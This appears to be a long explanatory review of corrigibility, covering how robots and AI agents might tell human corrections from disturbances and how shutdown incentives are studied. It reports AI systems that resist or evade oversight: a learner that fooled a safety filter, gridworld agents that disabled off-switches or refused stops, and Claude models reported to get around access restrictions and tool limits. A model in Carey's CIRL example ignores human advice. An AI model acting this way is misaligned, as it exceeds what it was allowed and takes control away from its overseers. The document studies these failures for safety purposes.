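The incentive to keep oversight from triggering has appeared in at least one experiment outside a gridworld. Langlois and Everitt cite 2018 work by William Saunders and colleagues in which a learned filter blocked a learner's dangerous actions, and the learner came to produce inputs that fooled the filter.

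*Discovering Agents*, a later paper by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), helps locate where any such adaptation would happen. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on in the cold. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater would work that way. Kenton and colleagues reason similarly that in reinforcement learning, the training process adapts to a change in what actions do, but the finished policy generally does not, because its parameters no longer change.

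So it matters whether a person starts to intervene before or after training ends. If a supervisor first appears at the doorway after the robot's parameters are fixed, they can stop it every day without teaching it to take the detour. But the robot may have already learned the detour if the supervisor was there during training, and it will then take the detour even on days when nobody is at the door. The distinction is less sharp for policies with memory, which can adjust their behavior without changing their parameters. The walking robot in *RMA* adjusts to a new payload this way within a fraction of a second, and a policy trained under many kinds of override could learn to adjust to overrides similarly.

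### Agents built on language models

Language models that carry out tasks by sending commands to software can also adapt while they work, with no change to their parameters. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models getting at data behind a fee or an access token on real websites, and using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The real-world impact was minimal, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. A fee or a tool limit is also a standing rule, whereas an override is a person or a program stepping in. Anthropic's *Improving our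 alignment and security efforts* describes something closer to an override, a classifier that blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Working around a restriction looks much like the delivery robot's detour, but the mechanism may be different. The robot's table contains nothing about supervisors, only lower numbers for the places where they stand. A language model has concepts of people, rules and permission, so it may work around a restriction even when it has the information that somebody put it there on purpose.

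## What distinguishes a correction from a disturbance?

No sensor measures a person's purpose, so a system that should accept corrections has to rely on cues that tend to accompany them. These could be how the contact feels, where the input enters the control loop, what the input reveals about the task, or who is giving it.

### How the contact feels

An accidental collision with a robot arm is usually short and sharp, whereas a person guiding the arm tends to press for longer and change direction more slowly. *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support* (2026) uses this difference to help people move an arm by hand. Its controller estimates the outside force, filters out variations faster than about 5 cycles per second (the expected limit of human movement), and uses the rest to assist the person.

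Classifiers can also label each contact as accidental or intentional. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Intent Classification during Human-Robot Contact*, trained several classifiers on data from a robot arm to distinguish accidental contact, various kinds of intentional contact, and no contact, with accuracy of up to 87 percent. The Human Robot Collaboration Lab's *Real-Time Classification of Intentional and Unintentional Physical Contacts* (2025) describes a similar classifier that works on about 200 milliseconds of joint data at a time. *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (2021) uses the label to make the arm react differently to accidental and intentional contact.

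Other recent classifiers score higher on related problems. The best networks in *Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2025) identified taps, pushes and grabs with about 96 percent accuracy, even in a pose missing from the training data. All the touches were deliberate, so accuracy on accidental contact was not measured. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) presents a classifier that distinguishes a person from a soft or hard object by touch, with 91 percent accuracy in real time. This could help separate a guiding hand from a snagged cable, but not from the shoulder of someone who has stumbled.

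A deliberate push is not always a correction either. The man with the hockey stick pushed SpotMini on purpose, so even a perfect detector of intentional contact would have classified his push the same way as a push from someone trying to keep the robot away from a child.

The feel of a contact is least reliable for telling a correction from a disturbance in an emergency. A person who sees a robot arm about to hit a child will slap or grab it as fast as they can, so their correction will feel like a collision. Even calm instructions can be ambiguous. *Tactile-Based Human Intent Recognition for Robot Assistive Navigation* (2025) tested a touch sensor with five people and classified their intentions with over 90 percent accuracy. But the user's palm never leaves the sensor, so a press that means "stop" often includes some forward pressure, and the classifier sometimes misclassified such presses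 as "speed up".

The surrounding situation can resolve some of this ambiguity, because the same sideways push can mean different things in different places. In *TATIC*, Song, Liang and Zheng (2026) collected pushes on a robot arm, each lasting between half a second and two seconds. Each push had one of five meanings: move the path, keep further away from the work area, slow down, stop, or switch to another target. A classifier that used only the arm's planned speed and the direction and strength of the force got an F1 score of 0.58 (F1 combines missed and false detections, and 1 is perfect). The score rose to 0.84 when the classifier also used the distance to the edge of the work area and how closely the force pointed towards each possible target. With all the available information, it reached 0.90. The classifier has no category for accidents, so it would assign one of the five meanings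 to a push caused by a stumble.

*LiHRA* (2025), a dataset of people working beside a robot, shows the same need for context. Its force estimates peak during intended contact and collisions, but also when the robot picks up or carries a box. In rehabilitation, a patient whose arm departs from the robot's assisted movement may want to go somewhere else or may be too weak to follow. *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability for Assist-as-Needed Upper-Limb Robots* (2026) tries to separate these two causes. It filters out brief impacts, but weakness and a change of mind can both last long enough to pass the filter.

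### When most contacts are accidents

Suppose 1 contact in 20 is a correction and the rest are bumps. Some physical signature, such as a slow and steady rise in force, appears in 90 percent of corrections and 10 percent of bumps. Out of 1,000 contacts, the robot would then experience:

| | Corrections | Bumps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the signature | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Without the signature | 5 | 855 | 860 |
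| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 contacts with the signature, or 32 percent, are corrections. If the robot changed its task every time it detected the signature, about two out of three changes would be responses to bumps. Labeling contacts by the signature is 90 percent accurate, which is lower than the 95 percent accuracy of labeling every contact a bump.

Accuracy measured in a laboratory is therefore a poor guide to a robot's accuracy in a corridor unless the mix of contacts is similar. If half of all contacts were corrections, 90 percent of the contacts with the same signature would be corrections. If only 1 in 20 contacts were corrections, reaching 90 percent would require the signature to appear in only about 0.5 percent of bumps.

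Waiting for a second push also helps. If both pushes show the signature and each is independent evidence, the probability of a correction rises from 32 to 81 percent. But a snagged cable can pull the same way many times, and then the repetition adds almost no evidence.

How much certainty the robot needs depends on what it will do. A probability of 32 percent may be enough for pausing, since an unnecessary pause often delays the task by only a few seconds. The same probability would be a poor reason to change how the robot does the task from then on.

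### Where the input enters

Suppose a person wants the sliding arm to rest 5 cm further along its rail. They can enter a new target or push the arm there. With r as the target position, the controller with an integrator is

u = −400(x − r) − 800∫(x − r) dt

and the arm obeys

2 d³x/dt³ + 40 d²x/dt² + 400 dx/dt + 800x = 800r + 400 dr/dt + dF/dt

The target appears in this equation both directly and through its rate of change, but the force appears only through its rate of change. Once both are steady, the equation reduces to x = r. If the person enters a target of 5 cm, the arm moves 5 cm and stays there. If they push steadily with 20 N, the arm moves out by nearly 5 cm and then returns to its old target against their hand. (A two-degree-of-freedom controller lets an engineer tune the responses to targets and forces separately.)

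Recognizing corrections by their entry point is attractive because the controller needs no information about people. The designer decides that whatever arrives at the target input is an instruction, and the controller follows it through its usual arithmetic.

Telling corrections from disturbances by where they enter the system works only if the right people can reach the correction input and use it on purpose. An intruder who gets hold of a robot arm's control tablet can enter a new target, and the arm will then hold its new position even when the owner pushes on it. People can also use the input by accident. Sorting by entry point misclassified both inputs on China Airlines Flight 140, where the accidental use of the go lever counted as an instruction and the first officer's deliberate push counted as a disturbance.

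Someone standing next to a robot may have no official input within reach, so a designer can make the robot's body an official input that they can operate by hand. *MOMO* (2026), a framework for teaching robots by touch, speech and a graphical interface, has a mode for detecting a person's intention. In this mode, the software ignores forces below 7 N. When its measure of the interaction along an axis passes a threshold, the arm's current position on that axis becomes part of its new path.

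The mode also turns off the robot's collision stop, because the stop might otherwise halt the robot when a person tried to guide it. A strong enough bump can therefore change the path without triggering the stop. Whoever turns on the mode has in effect decided in advance to treat any contact above the threshold as a correction.

### What a push reveals about the objective

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) proposes that robots treat a push as evidence about what the person wants. Robohub's 2018 article of the same title presents the argument. If the robot's objective is correct, any push is just a disturbance. But people often push because the robot is doing something wrong, which suggests that the objective needs to change.

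The fuller account by Losey and colleagues turns this into a statistical model. Let θ be the person's weights on features of the task, such as the height of the coffee mug, and let u_r and u_h again be the robot's and the person's torques in state x. The probability of the person's push is

P(u_h | x, u_r; θ) ∝ exp(Q(x, u_r + u_h; θ))

where Q is the total reward, by the person's own standards, that follows from the combined action if the robot acts optimally afterwards. People may push imprecisely, but they are more likely to push in ways that improve the result.

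Losey and colleagues would model a random disturbance by giving each push the same probability whatever θ is. A push is therefore a correction, rather than a disturbance, if its probability depends on θ. Suppose the robot assigns a 10 percent probability to the person wanting the mug carried low, and someone who wants that is four times as likely as anyone else to push it down. After a downward push, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 31 percent. If everyone is equally likely to push down, it stays at 10 percent and the robot has no reason to change its plan.

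The full calculation is too slow for a moving arm, so Losey and colleagues approximate it. The robot bends its planned path ξ_r in the direction of the push, which gives a path ξ_h that the person would presumably prefer. It then adds up each feature along both paths, writes the totals as Φ, and changes its estimate of the weights:

θ̂ₜ₊₁ = θ̂ₜ + α(Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

The step size α determines how much the robot learns from one push. Suppose α is 0.5, the robot gives height a weight of 0, and the push lowers the total for height from 6 to 5. The new weight is −0.5, which penalizes height, so the robot plans a lower path for the rest of the task. An arm under ordinary impedance control would have returned to its old path.

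Losey and colleagues compared these two responses with ten participants and a seven-jointed arm. During 15-second movements, participants had to make the arm hold a cup upright, carry it closer to the table or keep it away from a laptop. With the learning robot, they used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm followed the desired path more closely. On a seven-point scale, they gave the learning robot average ratings of 5.1 for understanding the task and 4.8 for collaboration, compared with 1.7 and 1.8 for the robot under impedance control. They did not find the learning robot any more predictable.

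The study was set up so that the pushes would be corrections. The researchers started the robot with a wrong objective, showed participants the path they should aim for, and told them to correct the arm. This is a fair test of learning from corrections, but it does not test whether the robot can tell a correction from an accidental push, because the study included no accidental pushes.

Even a real correction can contain accidental parts. While pushing the mug down, a person may also tilt it. If the total for tilt rises from 0 to 0.4, the update changes the weight on tilt from, say, −1 to −0.8, and the robot gives less priority to not spilling the coffee. Losey and colleagues therefore tried updating only the feature that changed the most. In a second study, with twelve participants, this led to fewer updates in the wrong direction. When the robot had both the height and the tilt wrong, it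 also ended with a better objective. When only the height was wrong, the robot did better on tilt but worse on height.

In *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons count any force on the robot above a threshold as a correction. Their software adds the corrected path to its examples of the task and uses the robot's earlier behavior or plan as an example of what not to do. The researchers tried this after watching eight people correct a robot arm and finding a significant delay between the start of an error and the person's response. This means the robot has usually been going wrong for a while by the time someone pushes it. Using the rejected behavior improved performance more than using the corrected path alone. But if someone bumped into this robot while it was doing the task well, it would learn to avoid a good path.

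Treating pushes as evidence also requires some idea of when people push. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise an arm that was placing colored shapes into matching holes. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 25 percent of its attempts for some participants and 75 percent for others. People were more likely to withhold necessary corrections from the worse arm and to give the better arm corrections it did not need. The researchers had expected people to trust the better arm and so miss some of its mistakes.

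A learning robot might read an unnecessary push as evidence against a good objective, or take the absence of a push as approval of a bad one. A more accurate model would have to include how people respond to the robot's past performance, as well as what they want from the task.

### Corrections the robot cannot represent

Suppose a person pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to their body, but the robot's objective has no feature for distance to people. If the push happens to move the arm slightly towards the table, the robot wrongly infers that the person wants it closer to the table. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) presents a method to prevent this kind of mistake by estimating whether a correction is relevant, meaning that it concerns a feature in the robot's objective.

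The method assumes that people don't waste effort. Someone who wants the arm closer to the table will push more or less straight down. If they push mostly sideways, they could have achieved the same change in height with much less force, so height was probably not what they wanted to change. The robot works out the smallest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u_h:

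β̂ = k / (2(‖u_h‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of joints and the pushes are in joint torques. For a seven-jointed arm, suppose a torque of 5 N m would have been enough. If the person applied 5.2 N m, β̂ is about 1.7, which suggests a relevant correction. If they applied 13 N m, β̂ is about 0.02. The robot converts this number into a probability of relevance using recorded pushes. It updates its objective fully if the correction is certainly relevant and not at all if it is certainly irrelevant.

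Bobu and colleagues got these recordings from twelve people, who corrected a robot arm's distance from the table, its distance from them or the angle of a cup. They then ran the calculation with different features removed from the robot's objective. The estimate β̂ was significantly higher when the objective included the feature that the person meant to correct. Corrections meant for a removed feature still changed the other features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned the wrong things.

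A push can be relevant to the robot's objective without being meant as a correction. If someone's elbow accidentally drops straight down onto the robot's arm, it pushes the arm efficiently toward the table, so the method would probably accept the push as a correction. A person who does want the arm lower may push so inefficiently that the robot learns little. The robot may also have no way to represent what the person wants, such as keeping the arm farther away from them. When it correctly classifies their push as irrelevant, it keeps its old objective. This stops it from learning something false about the table, but the arm stays too close to the person, and the robot has treated a genuine correction as a disturbance.

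### When the robot's model of the reward is wrong

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine tries to maximize a person's reward while learning from the person what that reward is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that such a machine has an incentive to accept human direction, because the direction carries information about the reward. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) showed that this incentive depends on the machine having a correct model of the possible rewards, and that a mistake in the model can make the machine ignore people altogether.

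In one of Carey's games, the machine can play safe and earn 1 for the person, or go ahead and earn 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so going ahead earns either 2 or −50. Only the person knows θ, and they recommend what to do. But there is a 10 percent chance that the machine's reward function contains a sign error. If it does, the machine calculates that going ahead earns 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it goes ahead whatever the person recommends.

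The error and the dangerous value of θ occur together 5 percent of the time. A loss of 50 in those cases lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases could raise it, so the person loses on average whatever they do. Adding a shutdown instruction does not help if the machine uses the same faulty reward function to decide whether to obey it.

The machine assumes that the person nearly always recommends the best action and occasionally picks one at random. Under the faulty reward function, going ahead is best for either value of θ, so a recommendation to play safe can only be a random pick. It is equally likely for either value, so the machine learns nothing about θ from it. Given its assumptions, the machine correctly classifies the recommendation as a disturbance by the standard of Losey and colleagues, even though the person is trying to prevent a loss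 of 50.

Carey proposes instead to hard-code the response to shutdown, so that the machine stops when told to, whatever it calculates. The person can then recommend playing safe and shut the machine down if it goes ahead. This earns 1 when the reward function is correct and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. The remedy fails if the faulty machine can find a route around the point where the person could shut it down.

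Learning from a push therefore works best for errors the designers anticipated, such as a wrong weight on a known feature. Adding features or uncertainty helps, but Carey argues that no practical system can be uncertain about everything that might matter. A shutdown instruction is most valuable when the designers have made a mistake they don't know about, which is also when the machine's interpretation of the instruction is least reliable.

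### Who has the right to correct

A delivery robot's owner and a thief might each pull it towards them with 20 N. The forces are the same and act at the same place, and each is good evidence of what the person pulling wants. Only the owner's pull is a correction, because only the owner has the right to redirect the robot, and a force sensor can't measure that right.

Soares and colleagues leave such judgments to a system's creators, whereas the coffee example leaves them to whoever is next to the arm. Deferring to whoever is nearby is reasonable for a household robot carrying that person's coffee, but less reasonable for a robot in a public street.

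However, authority alone does not make an input a correction. An owner who stumbles against the robot has the right to redirect it but was not trying to. A correction does not require authority either. A stranger who grabs a robot arm that is about to hit a child has no special right to control it, but the grab is a correction by the definition used so far, and the arm should give way. Authority is better understood as a rule about which corrections a system should act on, and how far. For example, a factory might let anyone stop an arm but let only a technician change its task.

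People may also want the final say for its own sake. *A Machine Learning Approach To Resolving Conflicts in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) found that participants preferred a passive robot, which left them more control, even though it was not the most efficient. A robot that inferred their goals perfectly might do the task better but take away control they wanted to keep.

Badges, passwords and cameras can help a robot identify a person, but not determine what that person is allowed to do. An owner, an employer or the law has to decide that, and someone has to give the system the decision. Credentials can also be stolen, so checking identity reduces the entry-point problem but does not remove it.

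Often nobody asks whether the person has authority because the designer has already decided. *Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tests robots in 168 simulated kitchen scenes in which a person interferes with the task. In some scenes, the person closes a refrigerator or turns on a faucet, and the robot must restore the previous state or adjust its plan. The benchmark classifies this as a disturbance, and success means completing the original task without touching the person. With the best manipulation policy, an agent that programs its own interruptions succeeded in 40.5 percent of these scenes, compared with 28.6 percent for an agent that regains control only when an action ends.

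The simulated person follows a script and has no reason for closing the refrigerator, so it is fair to call the action a disturbance. In a real kitchen, the person might own the refrigerator and want it shut because the food is getting warm, but a robot trained to score well on the simulated scenes would have practiced reopening it.

### Models and labels

The four criteria differ in how much a system has to represent about people and how much a designer can decide in advance.

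| Criterion | What the system needs | Does it need a model of people? |
|---|---|---|
| Feel of the contact | A classifier and labeled examples of contacts | Only of how their contacts feel |
| Entry point | A separate input for corrections | No, the designer's label is enough |
| Information about the objective | A model of how people's wishes affect what they do | Yes |
| Authority | Rules about who may change what, and a way to apply them | No, though it may need to identify individuals |

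A robot needs a model of what people want only to learn about its objective. It doesn't need the model if corrections arrive through a separate input, because the best response to anything on that input is to follow it. The designer has already distinguished corrections from disturbances for the robot, much as a programmer does by choosing whether a learner records an override as its own action.

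A label fails when the wrong person can reach the input or the right person cannot, and an engineer can check for many such cases before anyone uses the robot. A faulty model of what people want is harder to check, because the mistake may involve something its designers never thought of. Carey therefore favors a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, verified part working correctly, rather than on the whole model of the reward. This is a strong argument for stopping a machine that way, because the instruction to stop means the same thing in every task.

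Labels are less useful for teaching the robot how to do its task. If a designer labels a push as a correction, the robot still can't tell whether the person objected to the mug's height, its angle or its distance from the laptop. A robot with a model of what the person wants can learn from being pushed closer to one table that it should carry the mug lower over the next one too.

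## Can a system accept corrections and still reject disturbances?

A system can accept corrections and still reject disturbances if the two differ in a way the system can measure or a designer can build in. The simplest designs only change how much a machine yields to every force. Others add a separate input for corrections, and the most demanding designs change what an AI agent is rewarded for in training.

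### Giving way like a spring

Impedance control makes a robot respond to outside forces as a mass on a spring and damper would. *Variable impedance control and learning* (2020), a review, traces the approach to work that Hogan published in 1985. Let e be the distance between the arm's actual and planned positions, and F the outside force. The controller drives the motors so that

M ë + B ė + K e = F

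where the designer chooses the mass M, the damping B and the stiffness K. Under a steady push the first two terms fade to zero, so e = F/K. A push of 20 N moves an arm with a stiffness of 100 N/m by 20 cm, and an arm with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m by 2 cm.

A 20 N wind would move each arm just as far. Lowering the stiffness makes the arm easier to correct by hand and proportionally easier to disturb. *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), a survey of robots that learn to use touch and force, notes that the arm also gives way to joint friction and changes in payload if the model leaves them out. At 100 N/m, an unexpected half-kilogram load makes the arm sag by about 5 cm. An integrator would remove the sag, but it would also cancel the person's push.

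Admittance control works in the opposite order. A sensor measures the force, the controller calculates how a mass on a spring and damper would move under it, and a position controller makes the arm follow that motion. Suppose the sliding arm has a force sensor in its handle, and the calculation uses a spring stiffness of 100 N/m. When someone pushes the handle with 20 N, the target moves 20 cm and the arm follows. The position controller, which can include an integrator, still cancels the hand's force on the arm, so the arm moves only because its target has moved.

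If a cable snags on the arm and pulls it with 6 N, the handle's sensor does not register the force, and the integrator cancels it. Under impedance control with the same stiffness, the cable would drag the arm 6 cm off target. Admittance control can therefore accept a person's correction and reject a cable's pull, as long as the person pushes on the handle and the cable pulls elsewhere on the arm. A cable that catches on the handle moves the target as a hand would. The arm feels stiff to a person who grabs it anywhere other than the handle, unless the joints have force sensors too.

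The spring in the calculation returns the arm to its old position when the person lets go, so *Towards Collaborative Drilling with a Cobot Using Admittance Controller* (2020) leaves the spring out. With only a mass and a damping of 40 N per meter per second, a 20 N push moves the target at half a meter per second, and the target stays where the person leaves it. But the effects of errors also last without the spring, so a sensor that reads 1 N too high moves the target 2.5 cm every second until someone notices.

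*Compliance while resisting* (2025) also omits the spring, and models its damping on a shear-thickening fluid such as cornstarch in water, which resists fast movement disproportionately. A person can easily guide the robot by moving it slowly, while a sudden knock meets more resistance. The drawback is that the robot also resists a person who grabs it in an emergency.

A designer can also make a system yield to pushes in some directions and resist them in others. Hybrid force/position control does this by regulating force in some directions and position in the others. A robot arm carrying a mug of coffee could keep the vertical force near zero while holding the mug's horizontal position and orientation fixed. A person could then raise or lower the mug with a light push but could not tip it. However, a sleeve brushing against the mug could lower it just as easily.

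### Sending the correction as a reference

Unlike these designs, two-degree-of-freedom control lets an arm resist every push and still do what a person wants, if the person sends the correction as a new reference.

An ordinary PID controller responds only to the difference between the reference and the measurement, so one set of gains determines how the system responds to both new references and disturbances. Araki and Taguchi (2003), in *Two-Degree-of-Freedom PID Controllers*, show the resulting trade-off on a simple process with a delay. The gains that best rejected disturbances made the output overshoot a new reference by more than 50 percent. Gains that suited new references nearly removed the overshoot but made disturbance rejection substantially worse.

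The remedy gives the reference a path of its own. *From PID to ADRC and back* (2023) does this with a weight β that multiplies the reference in the proportional term. For the sliding arm with its integrator and a target r, the controller becomes

u = 400(βr − x) + 800∫(r − x) dt

In the arm's equation of motion, β multiplies only the term for the target's rate of change, so changing β cannot affect the response to a force. When the arm moves to a new target 5 cm away, it overshoots by about 11 mm with β = 1 and about 2.5 mm with β = 0.78. In both cases, a 20 N push moves the arm 4.6 cm before the integrator brings it back. In their own example, Araki and Taguchi removed the overshoot completely without changing the response to disturbances.

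*Controller Design*, a textbook chapter on PID control, recommends designing the feedback first, to handle disturbances and modeling errors, and then choosing the reference path. *Hierarchical 2-degree-of-freedom control combining Youla-Kucera parameterization and model predictive control* (2026) likewise leaves the reference out of its calculation when it designs the disturbance rejection. An engineer can thus make the arm much better at resisting pushes without making it any worse at following commands. With the disturbance observer, a 20 N push moves the arm only 1.3 cm, and the arm can still move to any new target.

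A designer can tune the response to reference changes and the response to disturbances independently only if the controller receives the reference and the measurement as separate signals. *Controller Design* notes that some systems provide only the error, so the designer has to compromise between the two responses.

This design, like any that identifies corrections by where they enter the system, follows an intruder's commands at the reference input and cancels a push meant to help. But for a person with access to that input, strong disturbance rejection does not conflict with correction.

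### Choosing a force threshold

A person beside the machine may be able to correct it only by pushing it. With a force threshold, the controller cancels forces below the threshold, but a harder push makes the machine stop, go limp or switch to hand guiding. The A300 autopilot had a threshold of this kind and disconnected at 33 pounds of force.

Suppose the peak force of a correction is equally likely to be anything from 5 to 45 N, and the peak force of an accidental bump anything from 0 to 25 N.

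| Threshold | Corrections missed | Bumps that cause a release |
|---|---|---|
| 5 N | 0% | 80% |
| 15 N | 25% | 40% |
| 25 N | 50% | 0% |

No force threshold can separate every correction from every disturbance, because the two overlap in strength. A low threshold suits a robot arm that only pauses when it detects a correction, but an arm holding up a heavy load needs a higher one so that it doesn't let go when someone brushes past it.

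The machine also has to estimate the force. Song and colleagues point out that methods based on a model of the robot are sensitive to noise and need a carefully tuned threshold. An error in the model can also bias the estimate in one direction. If the arm is carrying a kilogram that its model omits, the estimate includes about 10 N of downward force before anyone touches the arm. With a threshold of 15 N, a downward push of about 5 N then causes a release, but an upward push has to reach about 25 N.

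To guard against noise, a designer can require several high readings in a row. Suppose noise alone pushes 1 percent of readings over the threshold, and the robot takes 100 readings per second. If one reading is enough, the robot releases about once a second for no reason. If it needs five in a row and the errors are independent, this happens about once in three years. But the robot also responds a twentieth of a second later and ignores any slap shorter than that.

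Requiring repeated readings does not help if the false reading lasts. *PhantomTac* (2026), a security study, tested a humanoid robot that pulled back after five consecutive force readings at a threshold of 1.5 to 2.0 N. Normally, the robot touched a vase after about 2.5 seconds, and its readings reached the threshold at 2.7 seconds. When the researchers induced false force readings, the readings reached the threshold at 2.3 seconds and the robot pulled back without touching the vase.

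How hard a person has to push also depends on the controller. If someone holds the sliding arm 5 cm off target, the integrator keeps increasing the opposing force, so their push reaches even a 60 N threshold after one second. With a stiffness of 100 N/m and no integrator, a steady push reaches 15 N only when the arm is 15 cm off its path, so a person could hold it 10 cm away indefinitely without triggering a release.

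### Stopping the machine from outside the loop

A power cut does not have to overcome the controller's resistance. In *Controller Design*, the response of a feedback loop to a disturbance is

P/(1 + PC)

where P describes how the plant responds to a force and C how the controller responds to an error. Disturbance rejection comes from making C large. Cutting power to the motors has the same effect as setting C to zero, which leaves P, the response of the plant alone. The sliding arm then obeys

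2ẍ + 40ẋ = F

however large a command the integral has built up. A person pushing with 20 N can move the arm at half a meter per second against nothing but friction.

The same equation shows that with C at zero, the machine rejects no disturbances, even the ones it needs to reject. On a vertical rail without a brake, the arm's weight would pull it down at almost half a meter per second. The switch also works for anyone who presses it, by accident or on purpose.

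A power cut overrides the controller only if it disables every motor the controller can use and the controller cannot turn the power back on. Someone must also notice the problem and reach the switch in time. The plant must be safe without control, which rules out an aircraft such as the X-29 in flight.

These assumptions are harder to satisfy with more advanced systems. Carey and Everitt (2023) observe in *Human Control* that pulling the plug is enough for a simple system, but that suddenly switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous. It may also be ineffective if the system has already passed its work to other agents. They suggest that an ideal shutdown would end the system's influence on the world and responsibly hand control back to the user. Such a shutdown would require the system's cooperation, so it could not happen entirely outside the loop.

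A learning system may also prevent a stop in advance, as the agents in the off-switch gridworld did by disabling the switch. Designing the system so that it cannot refuse a stop once it arrives does not solve this problem, and can give the system a reason to keep the stop from arriving.

### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (ICML 2026) proposes a way to remove this incentive. The method converts almost any goal into one that makes the system accept updates, such as a shutdown or a new goal, through channels the designers have designated.

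The delivery robot receives a reward of 10 for taking the direct path, or 0 if the supervisor stops it, which happens half the time. Suppose it can now refuse the stop signal, or press a button that disables the signal but causes a delay that lowers its reward to 9.

Under this goal, the robot's best option is to go directly and refuse to stop, which gives it a reward of 10. If the designers forbid refusing, going directly gives only 5 on average, so the robot presses the button. If they instead give it a reward of 20 for each stop, it has a reason to wait until the supervisor signals.

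Hudson's method deliberately lets the agent refuse updates at no cost. This removes any reason to pay for another way of preventing them, such as pressing the button. The agent then trains on a new reward:

R_C(s, a, i) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δi

Here s is the state, a is the action, and i is 1 if the agent accepts updates during that action and 0 if it refuses them. Q is the total reward that the original goal would yield if the agent refused. If the agent accepts, it still receives Q, plus a small bonus δ. With δ = 1, the robot's options compare as follows.

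| Robot's choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept a stop | 5 | 11 |
| Disable the signal, refuse to stop | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the signal, accept a stop | 9 | 10 |

The agent's best choice is now to go directly and accept a stop. It collects the reward as soon as it chooses an action, and no later reward counts, so being stopped does not reduce its reward. It still plans ahead, because Q already includes the long-term value of reaching the destination.

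Hudson proved that the transformed goal gives the agent no incentive to prevent updates through designated channels, and that performance on the original task does not suffer before the first update signal. The agent also has no reason to avoid being overridden partway through an action. The proof assumes that the original goal places no value on the agent keeping it. The performance result also assumes that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has.

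### Testing the transformed goal

Hudson tested the method in a gridworld where an agent had to cross two tiles to reach a target. Each tile shut the agent down 90 percent of the time unless the agent had pressed a button to disable it. The agent could refuse the shutdown signal from one tile, which represented a designated channel, but not from the other, which was undesignated. The intended behavior was to disable the undesignated tile and accept a shutdown from the designated one. The table gives the results of 64 training runs per method, as percentages.

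| Training | Accepted the designated stop | Refused it | Disabled it in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.3 | 78.1 | 10.9 |
| Large reward for accepting | 9.4 | 75.0 | 10.9 |
| Refusal impossible | 0.0 | 0.0 | 62.5 |
| Transformed goal | 89.1 | 0.0 | 3.1 |

The signal came only 90 percent of the time, so 89.1 percent is close to the maximum. When the undesignated tile was already off, the agents that could not refuse disabled the designated stop even more often, in 79.7 percent of runs.

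The large reward for accepting a stop was 128, four times the reward for reaching the target, yet it made little difference. All the agents had first practiced routes on which they refused to stop, and those with the large reward may not have had enough further training to learn that accepting brought more reward. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about rewarding stops in general than about this training procedure.

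In a second gridworld, the agent earned reward for picking fruit, ripe or unripe. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy that picked only ripe fruit. Where fruit was most plentiful, agents with the transformed goal accepted an update in 98 percent of runs, and ordinary agents in 5 percent. Agents that could not refuse updates learned to avoid supervised fruit. They picked 0.33 pieces of it on average, compared with 7.8 for ordinary agents, and they also picked about a third fewer pieces of ripe fruit. A large reward for updates worked almost as well as the transformed goal where fruit was most plentiful, but where it was scarce, the reward led to updates in only 74 percent of runs, compared with 95 percent for the transformed goal. In a further experiment, language models rarely disabled a monitor when their prompt described a transformed goal, but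 the prompt also told them not to disable it.

The designated channel is easy to recognize in these gridworlds because it has its own tile and the agent has a separate choice to accept or refuse. On a real robot, the designers would have to define which signals count. Hudson takes that definition as given and warns that someone must decide who may use the channel and for what. An agent with a transformed goal would accept an update from a thief who gained access to the channel.

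The agent has no such reason to accept interference from other sources. The transformation preserves the original goal's ranking of actions, so a walking robot that resisted shoves before would still resist them. In the first gridworld, the designers wanted the agent to disable the undesignated stop. If a bystander stood in a robot's way to stop it, the robot could have the same incentive as before to get around them.

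The guarantee also has gaps within the designated channel. If the agent can prevent updates without losing any utility, the transformed goal gives it no reason to allow them, so the designers have to ensure that disrupting the channel lowers the agent's utility at least slightly. The agent might also block updates as an unintended side effect of its other actions, or cause serious damage before anyone sends one.

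### Obedience, vigilance and caution

A system that accepts every request to stop is only as safe as the person making the requests. Carey and Everitt include that person in their definition. They call a system shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the person requests a shutdown, the system shuts down with certainty, along with any agents it has created.
- **Vigilance:** the system ensures that the person requests a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect continuing to be worse than stopping.
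- **Caution:** the expected result of shutting the system down is never worse than neutral.

They proved that any such system has an expected U of at least 0, where U is the value of the outcome to the person and 0 is neutral. A vigilant person asks for a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and an obedient system complies, so the system continues only when continuing is expected to be at least as good as stopping. The overall result is therefore expected to be at least as good as always shutting down, and caution guarantees that always shutting down is expected to be at least neutral.

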